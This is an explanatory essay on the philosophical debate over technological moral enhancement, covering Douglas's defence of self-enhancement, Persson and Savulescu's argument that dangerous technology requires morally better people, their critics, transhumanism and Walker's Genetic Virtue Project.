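# Technological Moral Enhancement as a Response to Powerful AI

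## What moral enhancement and transhumanism mean

Some philosophers think technology has become so powerful that people should use it to make themselves morally better. In the most discussed version of this view, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that humans can now wipe out life on Earth, that traditional moral education will probably not improve people enough to prevent this, and that people should therefore develop and use biological means of moral improvement. They and their critics were at first concerned mainly with weapons, bioterrorism and climate change. Powerful artificial intelligence is a newer possible danger. It is also a possible remedy, because an AI system might help its user make better moral judgements.

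Moral enhancement is any deliberate improvement of a person's moral motives, judgement or behaviour. Parents and teachers have always attempted it, but the controversy concerns technological means, which philosophers usually have in mind when they use the term without qualification. Moral bioenhancement uses biomedical means such as drugs, brain stimulation or genetic methods. Cognitive enhancement improves memory, attention, reasoning or intelligence without directly changing moral motives. A stimulant that helps a student concentrate in an examination is one example. The line between moral and cognitive enhancement can blur in practice, since clearer reasoning may lead to better moral judgement, and some critics of moral bioenhancement hope to improve people morally in that way instead.

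Forsberg and Douglas's encyclopaedia entry *Moral enhancement* sorts proposals by target, metric and means. The target is the feature of mind or conduct that someone wants to change, and the metric is the scale on which it should improve. For instance, a drug (the means) might reduce a tendency to violence (the target) so that the person taking it commits fewer impermissible acts (the metric).

*On defining moral enhancement* (Raus, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) shows that the choice of definition can bias the debate. John Harris, a prominent critic of moral bioenhancement, counts only what works as an enhancement. By that definition, a drug that makes its taker morally worse is not a moral enhancement, so the discussion leaves out the risk of failure, which is one of the better reasons for caution. Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, reserves the word for raising people above the human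 norm, so giving a murderer such as Ted Bundy a normal sensitivity to suffering would be therapy. But nobody can say where the normal range of moral functioning ends without making a moral judgement, so it seems safer to let the term cover both therapy and improvement beyond the norm. The drawback is that this broad definition groups together very different undertakings, such as treating a few violent patients and altering a whole population, and evidence in favour of one does little to support the other.

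### Motives, judgement and behaviour

A woman's motives improve if she comes to care more about strangers, her judgement improves if she realises that a policy she supported is unjust, and her behaviour improves if she stops hitting people. These changes often happen together, but one can happen without the others.

Raus and colleagues describe an extreme case in which behaviour improves without any change in moral judgement. Jack is in prison for molesting a child and, despite a great deal of therapy, cannot see why it was wrong. Surgeons sedate him against his will and implant a chip that stops him from doing it again. His behaviour is now much better, but his desires and his opinion of them have not changed. Writers who look only at conduct can call this a moral enhancement. Harris would call it behaviour control, because he thinks moral enhancement has to improve a person's ability to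 think ethically. Someone may also arrive at sounder moral beliefs and go on acting as before. Defining moral enhancement by judgement therefore makes success hard to measure, since an observer can count assaults but cannot easily inspect a person's reflection.

Which target matters depends on what the enhancement is for. The implant succeeds as a way to protect children, even though it does not make Jack a good man. Someone concerned only with averting a catastrophe might likewise settle for changing behaviour and leave motives alone. Persson and Savulescu do not take this approach. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (Kudlek, 2022) interprets them as seeing the task as largely one of motivation, because people already know much of what is right but lack the will to do it.

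### Douglas on counter-moral emotions

In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) trace the academic debate to two papers in a 2008 special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. By April 2014 they had 85 publications to review. They found much of this literature too speculative, and asked other scholars to discuss realistic treatments for particular patients instead of the enhancement of all humanity. Persson and Savulescu, who wrote one of the two 2008 papers, thought moral enhancement urgent. Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the other, defending the much weaker claim that some moral enhancement would be permissible.

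Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, argues against what he calls the Bioconservative Thesis, which holds that it would be morally wrong for people to use biomedical enhancement even if it were technically possible and legal. He limits the thesis to people living now or within about a century, and to technologies that may plausibly exist by then. Opponents of enhancement often defend the thesis by pointing to effects on third parties. For example, someone who makes herself more intelligent may take jobs from people who have not done so. Douglas replies that such objections look much weaker when a person enhances her own morals, because on any plausible moral theory, one person's better motives tend to benefit others.

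On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to give her morally better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. One difficulty is that philosophers disagree about which motives are good, with some prizing correct reasoning and others sympathy. A motive that suits a parent also may not suit a judge, and a person already overwhelmed by sympathy hardly needs more.

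Douglas avoids the difficulty by looking for emotions to reduce. He calls emotions "counter-moral" if they are uncontroversially bad motives, or if they interfere with every motive anyone might plausibly think good. One example is a strong aversion to certain racial groups. It can bias a person who is trying to weigh two people's claims fairly, and it can also limit her sympathy for one of them, so people who value reason and people who value sympathy both have grounds for wanting it weaker. His other example, the impulse to violent aggression, is less clear-cut. When one person attacks another in the street, impulsive aggression may be exactly what morality requires of a bystander. Douglas therefore claims only that reducing some emotions would, under some circumstances, be a moral enhancement.

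Douglas then imagines a man called Smith, who can take a pill or undergo some similar intervention. Smith can expect to have better motives if he takes it, and at least some bad ones if he does not. The pill weakens certain emotions and has no side effects. Smith chooses freely, and for the best possible reasons. Douglas asks whether Smith would be wrong to take it. He argues that Smith surely has some reason to do so, just as a woman called Jones would have reason to weaken the same emotions by reflection and effort. The remaining question is whether anything outweighs that reason.

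Michael Sandel, a political philosopher, objects that enhancement expresses an unwillingness to accept "the given". Douglas agrees that it does, but asks why Smith should accept his own bad motives. He answers the complaint that pills are unnatural by separating three senses of the word, borrowed from David Hume. If "unnatural" means supernatural, the complaint is false, since science can study pills. If it means unusual, the only reason it gives against the pill is uncertainty about its effects. If it means artificial, in the sense of involving deliberate human action, the complaint would also count against Jones's self-education. Douglas also rejects the view that a change in Smith's fundamental traits must count against the pill, arguing that Smith has reason to keep only those traits that have some value.

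A subtler worry is that one person's virtue may tempt others to exploit it. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack (not the prisoner) and Jim, who agree on a quota in a depleted bay. Each can observe the other's motives but not his catch. Jim always acts in his own interest. In a second version, the pair are Sally and Sam, and Sam is as self-interested as Jim but has different payoffs.

| Choice | Payoff if the partner overfishes | Payoff if the partner keeps the quota |
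|---|---|---|
| Jim keeps the quota | 5 | 10 |
| Jim overfishes | 1 | 11 |
| Sam keeps the quota | 1 | 10 |
| Sam overfishes | 5 | 9 |

Suppose Jack has bad motives and always overfishes. Jim then does better by keeping the quota (5 against 1). If Jack becomes good and always keeps the quota, Jim does better by cheating (11 against 10). Sam does the opposite, cheating a bad partner and cooperating with a good one. Douglas concludes that Smith's enhancement is unlikely to cause a net increase in free-riding. His conclusion is reasonable but still a guess, since the two games show only that the effect can go in either direction, not which direction is more common among real people.

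The argument still refutes the thesis that biomedical enhancement is always wrong, if one grants its assumptions and expects some real people to be in Smith's position, because a single permissible case is enough to defeat that thesis. Douglas allows that it may still be wrong to develop the technology or permit its use, for instance because others would use it to make people more selfish. His assumptions also set aside side effects and coercion, which are central worries about any actual programme. The argument also doesn't show that Smith is obliged to take the pill, only that he may.

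Douglas says that in 2008 he had not yet claimed that an intervention could weaken racial aversion directly, without working through a person's beliefs. He made that claim later, arguing against Harris in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. Harris doubts that this aversion is a brute reaction, like an aversion to spiders, and thinks it more probably rests on false beliefs.

### Transhumanists and bioconservatives

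Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. In a passage reproduced in *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, he wrote that once enough people could say "I believe in transhumanism", the species would be on the threshold of a new kind of existence. Huxley meant a deliberate effort by humanity as a whole to transcend itself. Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism* credits the modern, technological sense to the philosopher Max More, who recalls in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that his own definition dates from 1990. In February 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom announced the World Transhumanist Association. His *Announcement* (1998) gives its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". According to Bostrom's essay *What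 is Transhumanism?* (1998), transhumanists are united by rejecting the assumption that the human condition is fundamentally constant. Bioconservatives, among them Sandel and the physician and ethicist Leon Kass, urge restraint in altering human beings. Some of them fear for equality between enhanced and unenhanced people. Sandel's deeper objection is to the wish to master human nature, which he would find troubling even if the results were good.

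Moral enhancement is not simply part of the transhumanist programme. The association, which has called itself Humanity+ since 2008, describes transhumanism as a movement for developing technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance "human intellectual, physical, and psychological capacities". That definition does not mention morals, though psychological capacities could include them. Conversely, a person can favour weakening Smith's racial aversion without wishing to take him beyond the range of people who already exist. The two could also conflict if moral enhancement were compulsory. Humanity+ wants to make technologies "widely available", which means offering them, and many transhumanists defend morphological freedom, a proposed right to modify one's own body and mind or to refuse modification.

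### Universal does not mean compulsory

Smith takes his pill by choice, so his enhancement is voluntary. If parents gave the same pill to a young child, who can neither consent nor refuse, the enhancement would be non-voluntary. Enhancement is compulsory when people may not refuse it, as when a court orders an offender to take a drug. A prisoner whose release depends on agreeing to the drug is a harder case, and Forsberg and Douglas list the validity of his consent among the open questions. Covert enhancement reaches people without their knowledge, for example through a chemical in the drinking water, which requires no cooperation from them. Moral education cannot be covert in this way because, as Raus and colleagues observe, it needs the active involvement of the learner, who therefore knows that it is happening and can usually stop.

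Embryo selection does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Raus and colleagues imagine a law under which fertility clinics may implant only embryos that lack certain genes associated with antisocial personality disorder. By a well-known argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the law makes no individual better than she would otherwise have been, because the children who are born would have had the same genes anyway and the rejected embryos never become anyone. Yet the society might contain more people who behave well. This is not moral enhancement on Douglas's definition, but Persson and Savulescu's talk of enhancing the moral character of humanity seems to include it.

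An enhancement's coverage is the share of a given group that it reaches, and a universal enhancement reaches everyone in the group. Coverage is separate from whether people have a choice. If every adult in a country freely chose to take Smith's pill, the enhancement would be universal among adults and entirely voluntary. A court order against one offender is compulsory but reaches only one person. Secretly treating the water supply would be covert and close to universal. If the government then announced it, the treatment would no longer be covert, but it would still be compulsory in effect for anyone without another source of water.

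Kudlek reports a typical version of the worry that moral bioenhancement would require compulsion. To succeed and be safe from abuse, it would apparently have to be global, but people will probably not volunteer on that scale. This raises the problem of compulsion and its threat to individual freedom. Even if both factual claims are true, compulsion follows only if we add the moral premise that the danger is grave enough to justify overriding a refusal. The claim about global reach is also open to doubt, and may hold for some dangers but not others. A voluntary programme would do little to stop a lone attacker with a biological weapon, who may well have declined enhancement. Climate change, by contrast, builds up from the ordinary failings of a great many people. According to Forsberg and Douglas, Persson and Savulescu have replied to Harris that improving even some proportion of the population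 would reduce risks of that sort.

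## The argument that dangerous technology requires morally better people

When Persson and Savulescu first published their argument in 2008, their main worry was cognitive enhancement. More intelligent people would speed up science, and faster science would give the few people who want to do great harm better means of doing it. On Kudlek's summary, the paper holds that such enhancements are a threat unless people also find effective ways to improve humanity's moral character. The two philosophers developed the argument in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) and in later articles. It has five premises and a conclusion:

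1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Technology magnifies the power to harm and puts it within reach of ever smaller groups.
3. Human morality evolved for life in small groups and for the near future, so it suits the modern world badly.
4. Moral education alone is too slow to correct this before a catastrophe.
5. The central moral dispositions have a biological basis, so biomedical means could in principle strengthen them.
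6. People should therefore look for safe and effective biomedical means of moral enhancement, and use them if they find any.

Someone who expects education or better laws to be enough could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion. The case for biomedical means in particular depends on premises 4 and 5, which are less well supported.

### Harming and benefiting

On any day, a driver in a city could kill several people by steering into a crowd. Very few drivers ever get the chance to save as many, because several people would have to be in a danger that the driver could remove. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, attribute this asymmetry to the way complex systems work. A person stays alive only while countless conditions all hold, and removing any one of them can kill her. There are therefore many more ways to damage such a system than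 to improve it.

Persson and Savulescu add a second, less convincing argument. A killer deprives his victim of all the good that the rest of her life would have contained. A rescuer, they say, cannot claim credit for all of that good, because the woman he saves can enjoy it only if many other conditions also hold. So a killing would do more harm than a rescue does good, even if the two were equally easy. But in their reply to Harris, they define benefiting someone as making her better off than she would have been without the action. By that definition, a rescuer who prevents a certain death gives the woman the whole value of her remaining life, which is what a killer would have taken. Premise 1 doesn't need the argument about credit, since it is enough that people have more opportunities and methods for doing harm.

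Harris rejects the premise, arguing that a permanent measure such as a smallpox vaccine may save at least as many lives as the disease would have taken. Persson and Savulescu answer that the World Health Organization needed ten years and a programme covering every country to eradicate smallpox. A deliberate release of the virus, they argue, could kill as many people much sooner and would take less medical knowledge than discovering a vaccine.

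Charity is a harder case for them. By their own figure, most people in rich countries could fairly easily save 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies. They reply that this opportunity exists only because the world is so unequal and because other people have already built the agencies. A fair comparison, they think, would imagine equally efficient "harm" agencies and no laws or security measures against using them. This defends the claim that harming is easier than helping as a claim about what people could do if nothing stopped them. In the actual world, how easily someone can do harm also depends on the laws and security measures that the comparison removes.

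The greatest harm Persson and Savulescu consider is "ultimate harm", an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible. There is no corresponding ultimate benefit, because nobody can ensure that worthwhile life continues forever. Harris objects that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu reply that killing him saves the world only until the next madman or asteroid, whereas its destruction would have been permanent. They regard the disvalue of ultimate harm as indefinitely high because it would prevent an indefinitely large number of future lives.

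In support of premise 2, they observe that a small number of states acquired the power to destroy the world around the middle of the last century, and say that perhaps millions of people will acquire it in this one, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, cyberterrorism or the deployment of artificial intelligence. Their main example is a strain of mousepox that scientists in Australia produced by accident and that killed almost every infected mouse. The scientists published the work on the internet, where it might help terrorists to modify smallpox. The example supports the claim that small groups may soon be able to kill on an enormous scale. It gives less support to the claim that they could cause ultimate harm, because even a very lethal epidemic would probably leave survivors who could have worthwhile lives and descendants. If the danger is the death of hundreds of millions rather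 than ultimate harm, the argument is still serious, but the stakes are no longer indefinitely high.

### A morality suited to small groups

For most of their history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected only the land around them. Savulescu and Persson (2012) argue in *Unfit for the future*, an article drawn from the book, that human moral psychology still suits those conditions. People care most about family and friends and mistrust strangers. Their argument also relies on several less familiar tendencies.

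One is a bias towards the near future. A patient may feel great relief when the hospital postpones a painful operation by a day, although the delay makes the operation hardly any less likely. Her relief is too great to be a sensible allowance for uncertainty. The same bias makes it easier to ignore climate damage that will fall mainly on later generations.

People also feel roughly as much sympathy for one sufferer as for a hundred, even though helping the hundred may take a hundred times the effort. The help they are willing to give each person therefore falls as the number grows. Their sympathy is weaker still for what economists call statistical lives, meaning people they know only as part of a total.

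A third tendency is that people feel responsible in proportion to what they cause. They feel little responsibility for what they merely allow, such as a death from poverty that a donation would have prevented. For the same reason, they feel little responsibility for a small part in a joint harm. If many people occasionally walk across a lawn until the grass dies, each feels much less guilty than a person who ruined it alone. Persson and Savulescu think the same happens with carbon emissions.

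Some of this may not be a defect. Many philosophers accept the act-omission doctrine, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than failing to benefit. On this view, a weaker sense of responsibility for omissions is partly correct. Persson and Savulescu reject the doctrine but admit it is controversial.

Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021), in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, argue that the evolutionary explanation adds little to the argument. Persson and Savulescu identify the faults in human psychology by looking at present problems such as terrorism and climate change, and could do so without any theory about early humans. A theorist can also choose which dispositions to call outdated. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a similar evolutionary explanation, but he called the demand for a just distribution outdated because he thought it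 endangered free markets. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio add that researchers disagree about whether early human life was as violent as the theory assumes.

The biases survive this criticism, since the patient's relief is the same whatever its origin, but the criticism weakens a step towards premise 4, the assumption that dispositions with an evolutionary origin must change slowly. The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan attack that assumption by comparing hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only when they detect a predator. They argue that people become more inclusive once outsiders no longer seem threatening. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, reply that this explains only some of the tendencies. Nobody feels threatened by future generations, yet people discount their interests. Favouritism towards relatives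 also flourishes in royal courts and rich societies, where outsiders pose little danger. This is a good reply about the near future and the family, but it shows only that these tendencies persist in very different surroundings, not that a drug would alter them more easily than a change in upbringing would.

### Altruism and a sense of justice

Persson and Savulescu propose strengthening two dispositions, altruism and a sense of justice. By altruism they mean wanting things to go well for others for their own sake. They consider it a universal element of morality, and point out that several world religions teach something like the Golden Rule. But altruism aimed only at the greatest total well-being could leave some people much worse off than others, which many would find unfair. They therefore include a sense of justice, by which they mean a desire to do what one thinks is just or fair.

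Both dispositions are motives, which fits Persson and Savulescu's narrow definition of moral enhancement. Under this definition, enhancement must make a person more disposed to try to do what she thinks is right, for its own sake. A woman who becomes a better swimmer is more able to save people from drowning, but she is not morally better for it. Someone who behaves well only from fear of punishment has not improved morally either. Reducing greed, envy or anger counts as moral enhancement only in a wider sense, because it removes obstacles to altruism and justice without strengthening them. Weakening violent aggression, one of Douglas's examples, would presumably count only in this wider sense.

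People can want more strongly to do what is just without knowing what justice requires. Some think it means getting what one deserves, others that it means respecting rights or distributing welfare equally. Persson and Savulescu accept that only moral reasoning can settle this, and that it is also needed to determine how far altruism should extend. This matters a great deal for terrorism, because a bomber who believes he is avenging an injustice may already have a very strong desire to do what he thinks is just. Strengthening that desire without correcting his beliefs could make him more dangerous.

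Persson and Savulescu's evidence that moral dispositions have a biological basis includes a striking similarity between identical twins in their sense of justice. They also cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's claim that women have, as a rule, a greater capacity for empathy than men. This claim is weaker evidence than they suggest, since girls and boys are also brought up differently. Persson and Savulescu agree that a disposition may respond to education even if it has a strong genetic component, and researchers could know that it has one without knowing how to change the disposition safely. Premise 5 thus establishes that biomedical enhancement is possible in principle, but not that oxytocin or any other substance achieves it.

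### Destruction by a few and failure by many

The argument covers both the lone attacker with a biological weapon and the ordinary failings that together cause climate change. An improvement that averts one of these dangers could leave the other almost unchanged.

The risk of deliberate destruction depends on the worst-disposed people who have access to the weapons. As such weapons spread, a very small number of malevolent or deranged people is enough to increase the risk for everyone, however decent the average person becomes. Persson and Savulescu also think that killing at a distance is psychologically easier, because the attacker does not see the blood that would normally repel him. They want stronger sympathy and a stronger sense of justice to replace that repulsion. Harris points out that incompetent or stupid people with such weapons are dangerous too. Persson and Savulescu agree,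 and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is enough.

Persson and Savulescu model collective failure on the tragedy of the commons. A group of herdsmen share a pasture that will support them only if most of them limit their grazing. If one herdsman holds back and the others don't, he loses grass and gains no security, so he has reason to hold back only if he trusts enough of them to do the same. Without trust, most keep grazing as before and all of them starve. Trust is harder to maintain among billions of polluters, who do not know one another and whose separate contributions nobody can detect. Persson and Savulescu report that in 2015 people used about 1.4 times the resources the Earth could provide that year.

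Persson and Savulescu (2012) do not expect technology alone to solve this problem. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, the final chapter of their book, they note that cars powered by hydrogen fuel cells were already possible but too expensive to attract many buyers, and that the price would not fall until demand rose. That is a real obstacle, but if a clean technology becomes cheaper than the dirty one, people can adopt it without becoming more altruistic.

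Where clean alternatives remain expensive, effective measures need legislation, and in a democracy that means persuading voters to accept costs for the sake of strangers and people not yet born. Some defenders of democracy appeal to the jury theorem, a mathematical result that the majority is almost certain to be right if there are enough voters and each has a 51 per cent chance of choosing correctly. Savulescu and Persson answer that shared biases may push each voter's chance below 50 per cent, in which case the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

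The theorem assumes that people judge independently, but real voters influence one another, so "almost certain" is too strong. The reply still helps their case, because on this model the result would reverse if the average voter went from judging correctly just under half the time to just over half. A similarly small improvement in the average person would do almost nothing to stop a lone attacker. Modest moral enhancement therefore looks more promising against collective failure than against the deliberate destruction that the argument began with.

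### What 2,500 years of moral teaching show

Persson and Savulescu's main reason for thinking education insufficient is that people's morals have improved far less than their technology in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers. They distinguish progress in moral doctrine from progress in conduct. Most people now accept that race and sex are morally irrelevant, for example, and punishments have become less barbarous. But accepting a doctrine is easier than living by it, and the killings in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s showed how quickly people can return to brutality. Technical skill is also easier to pass on, because a person can learn to use a powerful machine after fairly short training, while every generation has to begin its moral training again.

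This explains why a gap between power and morality might keep growing, but it does not show that education fails. Moral and technological progress have no common unit. Even if they did, education would only have to make people good enough to avoid catastrophe, not keep pace with engineering, and comparing the two kinds of progress would not establish how good that is.

An average over 2,500 years may also hide faster progress in recent times. Persson and Savulescu accept that moral concern has widened over the last couple of centuries, especially since the Second World War, although they warn that scarcity could reverse this. They also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. They reply that a single outbreak of violence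 could now end all life. This danger is a reason to want more moral improvement than education has achieved so far, but it does not show that education has achieved little.

Biomedical methods share part of this difficulty. Each generation would have to take a moral drug again, just as each has to learn its morals again, and only a genetic change that children inherit would avoid this. Persson and Savulescu also concede that discovering effective methods may take decades, and quite possibly too long. Premise 4 thus compares a method with a modest record to one with no record yet. This is a sensible reason to investigate the second method, provided that doing so does not take effort away from the first.

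### Fenton's objection

Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that the argument counts against scientific progress. Moral bioenhancement requires much more science, which cognitive enhancement might help produce, but the same science could give attackers better weapons. Stopping the research would avoid that added danger but also give up the remedy. Persson and Savulescu do not call for a halt, but Fenton thinks their reasoning makes a halt seem prudent.

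She also thinks that they undervalue what science offers. In their 2008 paper, they imagine a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, and call it "almost crazy" to take part. They argue that scientific advances would likewise slightly improve an already high quality of life while slightly increasing the risk of death. Fenton replies that many people do not have a high quality of life. Someone who lives with disability or depends on failing crops could gain a great deal. Refusing cognitive enhancement could also endanger humanity, for instance if only enhanced scientists would find a way to reverse the effects of carbon emissions in time.

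Harris had made a similar complaint, and Persson and Savulescu replied that they had called scientific progress worse only "in one respect", not overall. They later went further, speculating that technological development became worse overall about half a century ago, when it produced the means of ultimate harm, and that it will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. They still did not recommend stopping, because humanity has almost no chance of giving up its destructive power and moral enhancement depends on further science. They would allow cognitive enhancement to speed up research and direct some of that research towards moral bioenhancement.

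This position is consistent, because a development can have made things worse even though stopping it now would make them worse still. *The current debate*, a later discussion of the exchange, claims that Persson and Savulescu never answered Fenton's point that moral bioenhancement itself requires scientific progress, including cognitive enhancement. Their reply to Harris does answer it in outline, but leaves open which kind of enhancement should come first. If cognitive enhancement arrives early and speeds up all research, it also speeds up work on weapons, even if some of the effort goes to moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that putting moral enhancement first would threaten its own development.

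In 2011, Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton's complaint about benefits. They said their argument depended on giving special weight to even very slight risks of a major catastrophe, not on undervaluing the benefits of science. This weighting is understandable if the catastrophe might be ultimate harm. But it applies equally to the risk that humanity, having refused cognitive enhancement, will lack a defence against an epidemic or an asteroid. Since there are such risks on both sides, the weighting cannot decide the matter alone.

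### The later, more cautious claim

By 2017 Persson and Savulescu were describing their proposal as "cautious" rather than "confident", meaning that it did not claim biomedical means are the most effective kind of moral enhancement. They deny ever offering a "magic bullet", and regard biomedical enhancement as one part of a response that also includes cultural and social measures. They accept that people may misuse it and that researchers may never find a safe and effective method. They also acknowledge a "bootstrapping" problem, in that the people who develop and administer moral enhancement will be the same imperfect people who need it. They answer that the risk of doing nothing is graver, and they do not rule out imposing enhancement without consent.

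Many of the faults behind premise 3 are biases in people's sympathy, which favours relatives, friends and the near future. Persson and Savulescu admit that no biomedical means of making sympathy less partial is in sight, although they think future methods may make it stronger. A father whose sympathy becomes stronger but no less partial may just do more for his own children. They reply that many people's sympathy is too weak as well as too partial, and that weak sympathy will not extend to strangers even after education has removed the prejudice against them. This makes stronger sympathy a useful addition to education, but education would still have to provide much of the moral improvement that, according to premise 4, it cannot provide quickly enough.

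Powell and Buchanan accept that biomedical means should be an option, but call this "not a very interesting argument", because it does not establish how much priority such means deserve. Persson and Savulescu answer that some critics, including Harris, give biomedical means no role. They also go further than recommending research, since they think biomedical enhancement is likely to be one of several *indispensable* means. The premises do not establish this. They support looking for such means as a precaution, but education and institutions might still turn out to be enough.

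Powell and Buchanan argue that institutions can make people treat foreigners as equals even if they feel no sympathy for them. Persson and Savulescu's best reason for the stronger claim is their reply that voters in a democracy must first elect politicians who will create such institutions, and that most will not do so unless their moral attitudes change. But the same voters would have to fund research into moral bioenhancement and then agree to undergo it. If they are too selfish to accept a carbon tax for the sake of future generations, it is not clear why they would take a drug that would make them willing to accept it.

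## How transhumanists understand moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu want to change human dispositions because they fear what people will do with technology, whereas transhumanists are usually motivated by hope. Brey (2008) reports that transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom and Max More see no moral imperative that could justify an embargo on enhancement technologies.

The two camps still overlap. Savulescu and Bostrom co-edited the collection *Human Enhancement*, and *An Innate Despair*, a critique of transhumanism, counts both men as adherents. The sociologist James Hughes, who founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom in 2005, has written at length about engineering virtue. But people who favour one type of enhancement often reject another, as *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* points out. Whether moral enhancement is a transhumanist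 idea depends on how far it is meant to go and why anyone should want it.

### Two senses of "human"

In *Moral Transhumanism* (2010), Persson and Savulescu distinguish being human in the biological sense, which means belonging to the species Homo sapiens, from being human in the moral sense, which means the opposite of "inhuman", or cruel and heartless. They argue that biomedical research and therapy should make biological humans more human in the moral sense, even if they cease to belong to the species. In their view, remaining biologically human is unimportant because belonging to Homo sapiens does not itself give anyone moral value. But they think civilisation is in danger if people do not become more moral.

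Persson and Savulescu would see nothing to regret if genetic changes left a group of people unable to have children with anyone outside the group, and they would welcome it if those people were also kinder and fairer than anyone now alive. Their view is transhumanist in the full sense, since it accepts going beyond the species. But Julian Huxley looked forward to a new kind of existence for its own sake, while Persson and Savulescu would accept one for the sake of safety.

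Their claim about moral value is plausible. It would be wrong to kill a gentle and intelligent visitor from another planet, although she is not human. But people may still have reason to care about remaining human. A man can care a great deal about his family without believing his relatives have more moral value than other people.

A modest version of moral enhancement would only raise people to the level of the most moral people now alive. Some people already give away much of their income, or risk their lives to hide strangers from persecution. If a safe treatment made everyone else as good as they are, nobody would exceed human limits, and little about the change would be transhumanist except the use of biotechnology. The argument from dangerous technology supports the modest version about as well as the radical one, because it requires people to be good enough to avoid catastrophe and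 gives no reason to think that only a new species could be. However, the modest version might leave some common faults in place, such as the bias towards the near future, because the best people alive may share them.

### Walker's Genetic Virtue Project

Mark Walker, a philosopher at New Mexico State University, has a proposal that takes living people as its models. *Genetic Virtue* (Walker 2003) starts from the idea that ethics exists to make people's lives and the world better. Philosophers can say what "better" means, but somebody must put their conclusions into practice. Schools, social norms and laws do so by influencing how people grow up and live. Walker proposes to influence their biology too, by promoting genes that make virtues easier to acquire. He first called this the Genetic Virtue Program and later, in *Enhancing genetic virtue* (2009), the Genetic Virtue Project.

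Walker looks beyond upbringing because some evil seems to him to come from human nature. He describes a news story from November 2003 about a fight in an affluent part of Canada, where about 90 teenagers used bats and knives, leaving one dead and three in critical condition. He says that poverty and war cannot explain the fight, and that evil of this general kind exists in every known society. Specker and colleagues discuss this argument alongside Persson and Savulescu's but note that Walker thinks human nature is to some degree wicked, not just badly suited to modern conditions.

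The argument is weaker than it looks. All known societies share human nature, but they also share rivalry, scarcity and many parents who make mistakes, and a brawl in a rich suburb shows only that wealth is not enough to prevent violence. Jamie Bronstein objected that history does not make further improvement through socialisation as improbable as Walker assumes. Walker replied that he had never denied the prospect of such improvement. He needs only the weaker claim that upbringing cannot remove all evil, but then the value of the project depends on how much evil would remain after better upbringing, which nobody knows.

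The project would divide the work between three disciplines. Ethicists would describe how a truthful, just or caring person behaves. Psychologists would measure how much people behave in these ways, break each virtue down into simpler traits (caring might include empathy and a tendency to comfort others), and estimate how much of the variation between people is genetic. Geneticists would look for the genes involved. Doctors could then select embryos that carry these genes, or alter embryos that do not.

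This depends on the hypotheses that lasting character traits exist and include virtues, that some virtues are partly heritable, and that scientists can find and control the genes responsible. Walker admits that his evidence for heritability is "somewhat circumstantial". Some social psychologists deny that lasting character traits exist, arguing that situations determine what people do. In one version of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, 26 of 40 subjects followed instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum of 450 volts. Walker answers that both character and situation may matter, and that the experiment might reveal a trait, obedience to authority, which nearly everyone shares. This answer preserves the hypothesis that traits exist but makes moral enhancement harder, because if ordinary people hurt a stranger out of obedience, making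 them somewhat more caring may not be enough to stop them.

Walker mainly defends the project with what he calls a "companions in innocence" argument. He claims that every objection to the project has a counterpart that applies to moral upbringing. Nobody thinks these counterparts are good enough reasons to stop teaching children to be honest, so he argues that the original objections should not stop the project either. He assumes that it is acceptable to use biotechnology for other enhancements, such as stronger immune systems.

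One objection is that people with favourable genes would deserve less credit for their virtue. Walker imagines identical twins, Jill and Lil, adopted at birth by different families. Jill grows up among vicious people who care little for virtue, while Lil's society works extraordinarily hard to teach it. If the twins turn out equally virtuous, Jill deserves more praise because she overcame more. But it would be absurd to conclude that Lil's society should stop teaching virtue.

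Another objection is that people with selected genes would not choose freely, and so could not be truly virtuous. Walker replies that the project would copy the genes of people known to be virtuous. If a person's genes have not prevented him from being virtuous, they would not prevent his clone from being virtuous either. Genes also influence character without determining it. A child with genes for caring would probably not become caring in a Nazi youth camp. Walker hopes only to make people better equipped to learn virtue.

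These are good replies to the charge that the resulting people would not be genuinely virtuous, but they are less convincing as a defence of the method. Families teach different things, so one family's mistaken idea of virtue seldom spreads to a whole generation, but a large genetic programme could give the same mistake to millions of children and their descendants. Many people would also object if a government took over every child's moral upbringing and allowed no alternative, and Walker's comparison gives them an equally good objection to a compulsory genetic programme. His argument does more to support letting parents choose genetic enhancement than requiring it for everyone.

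### Hughes on several virtues at once

Strengthening a single trait can do harm, as it might if a father became more sympathetic but still favored his own children. Hughes argues in *Moral Enhancement Requires Multiple Virtues* (2014) that the debate has focused too much on whether one trait, such as empathy or intelligence, is always good. Both religious and secular theories of virtue describe several virtues that temper and inform one another as a person's character matures. Hughes proposes using electronic, pharmaceutical and genetic methods to enhance such a set of virtues.

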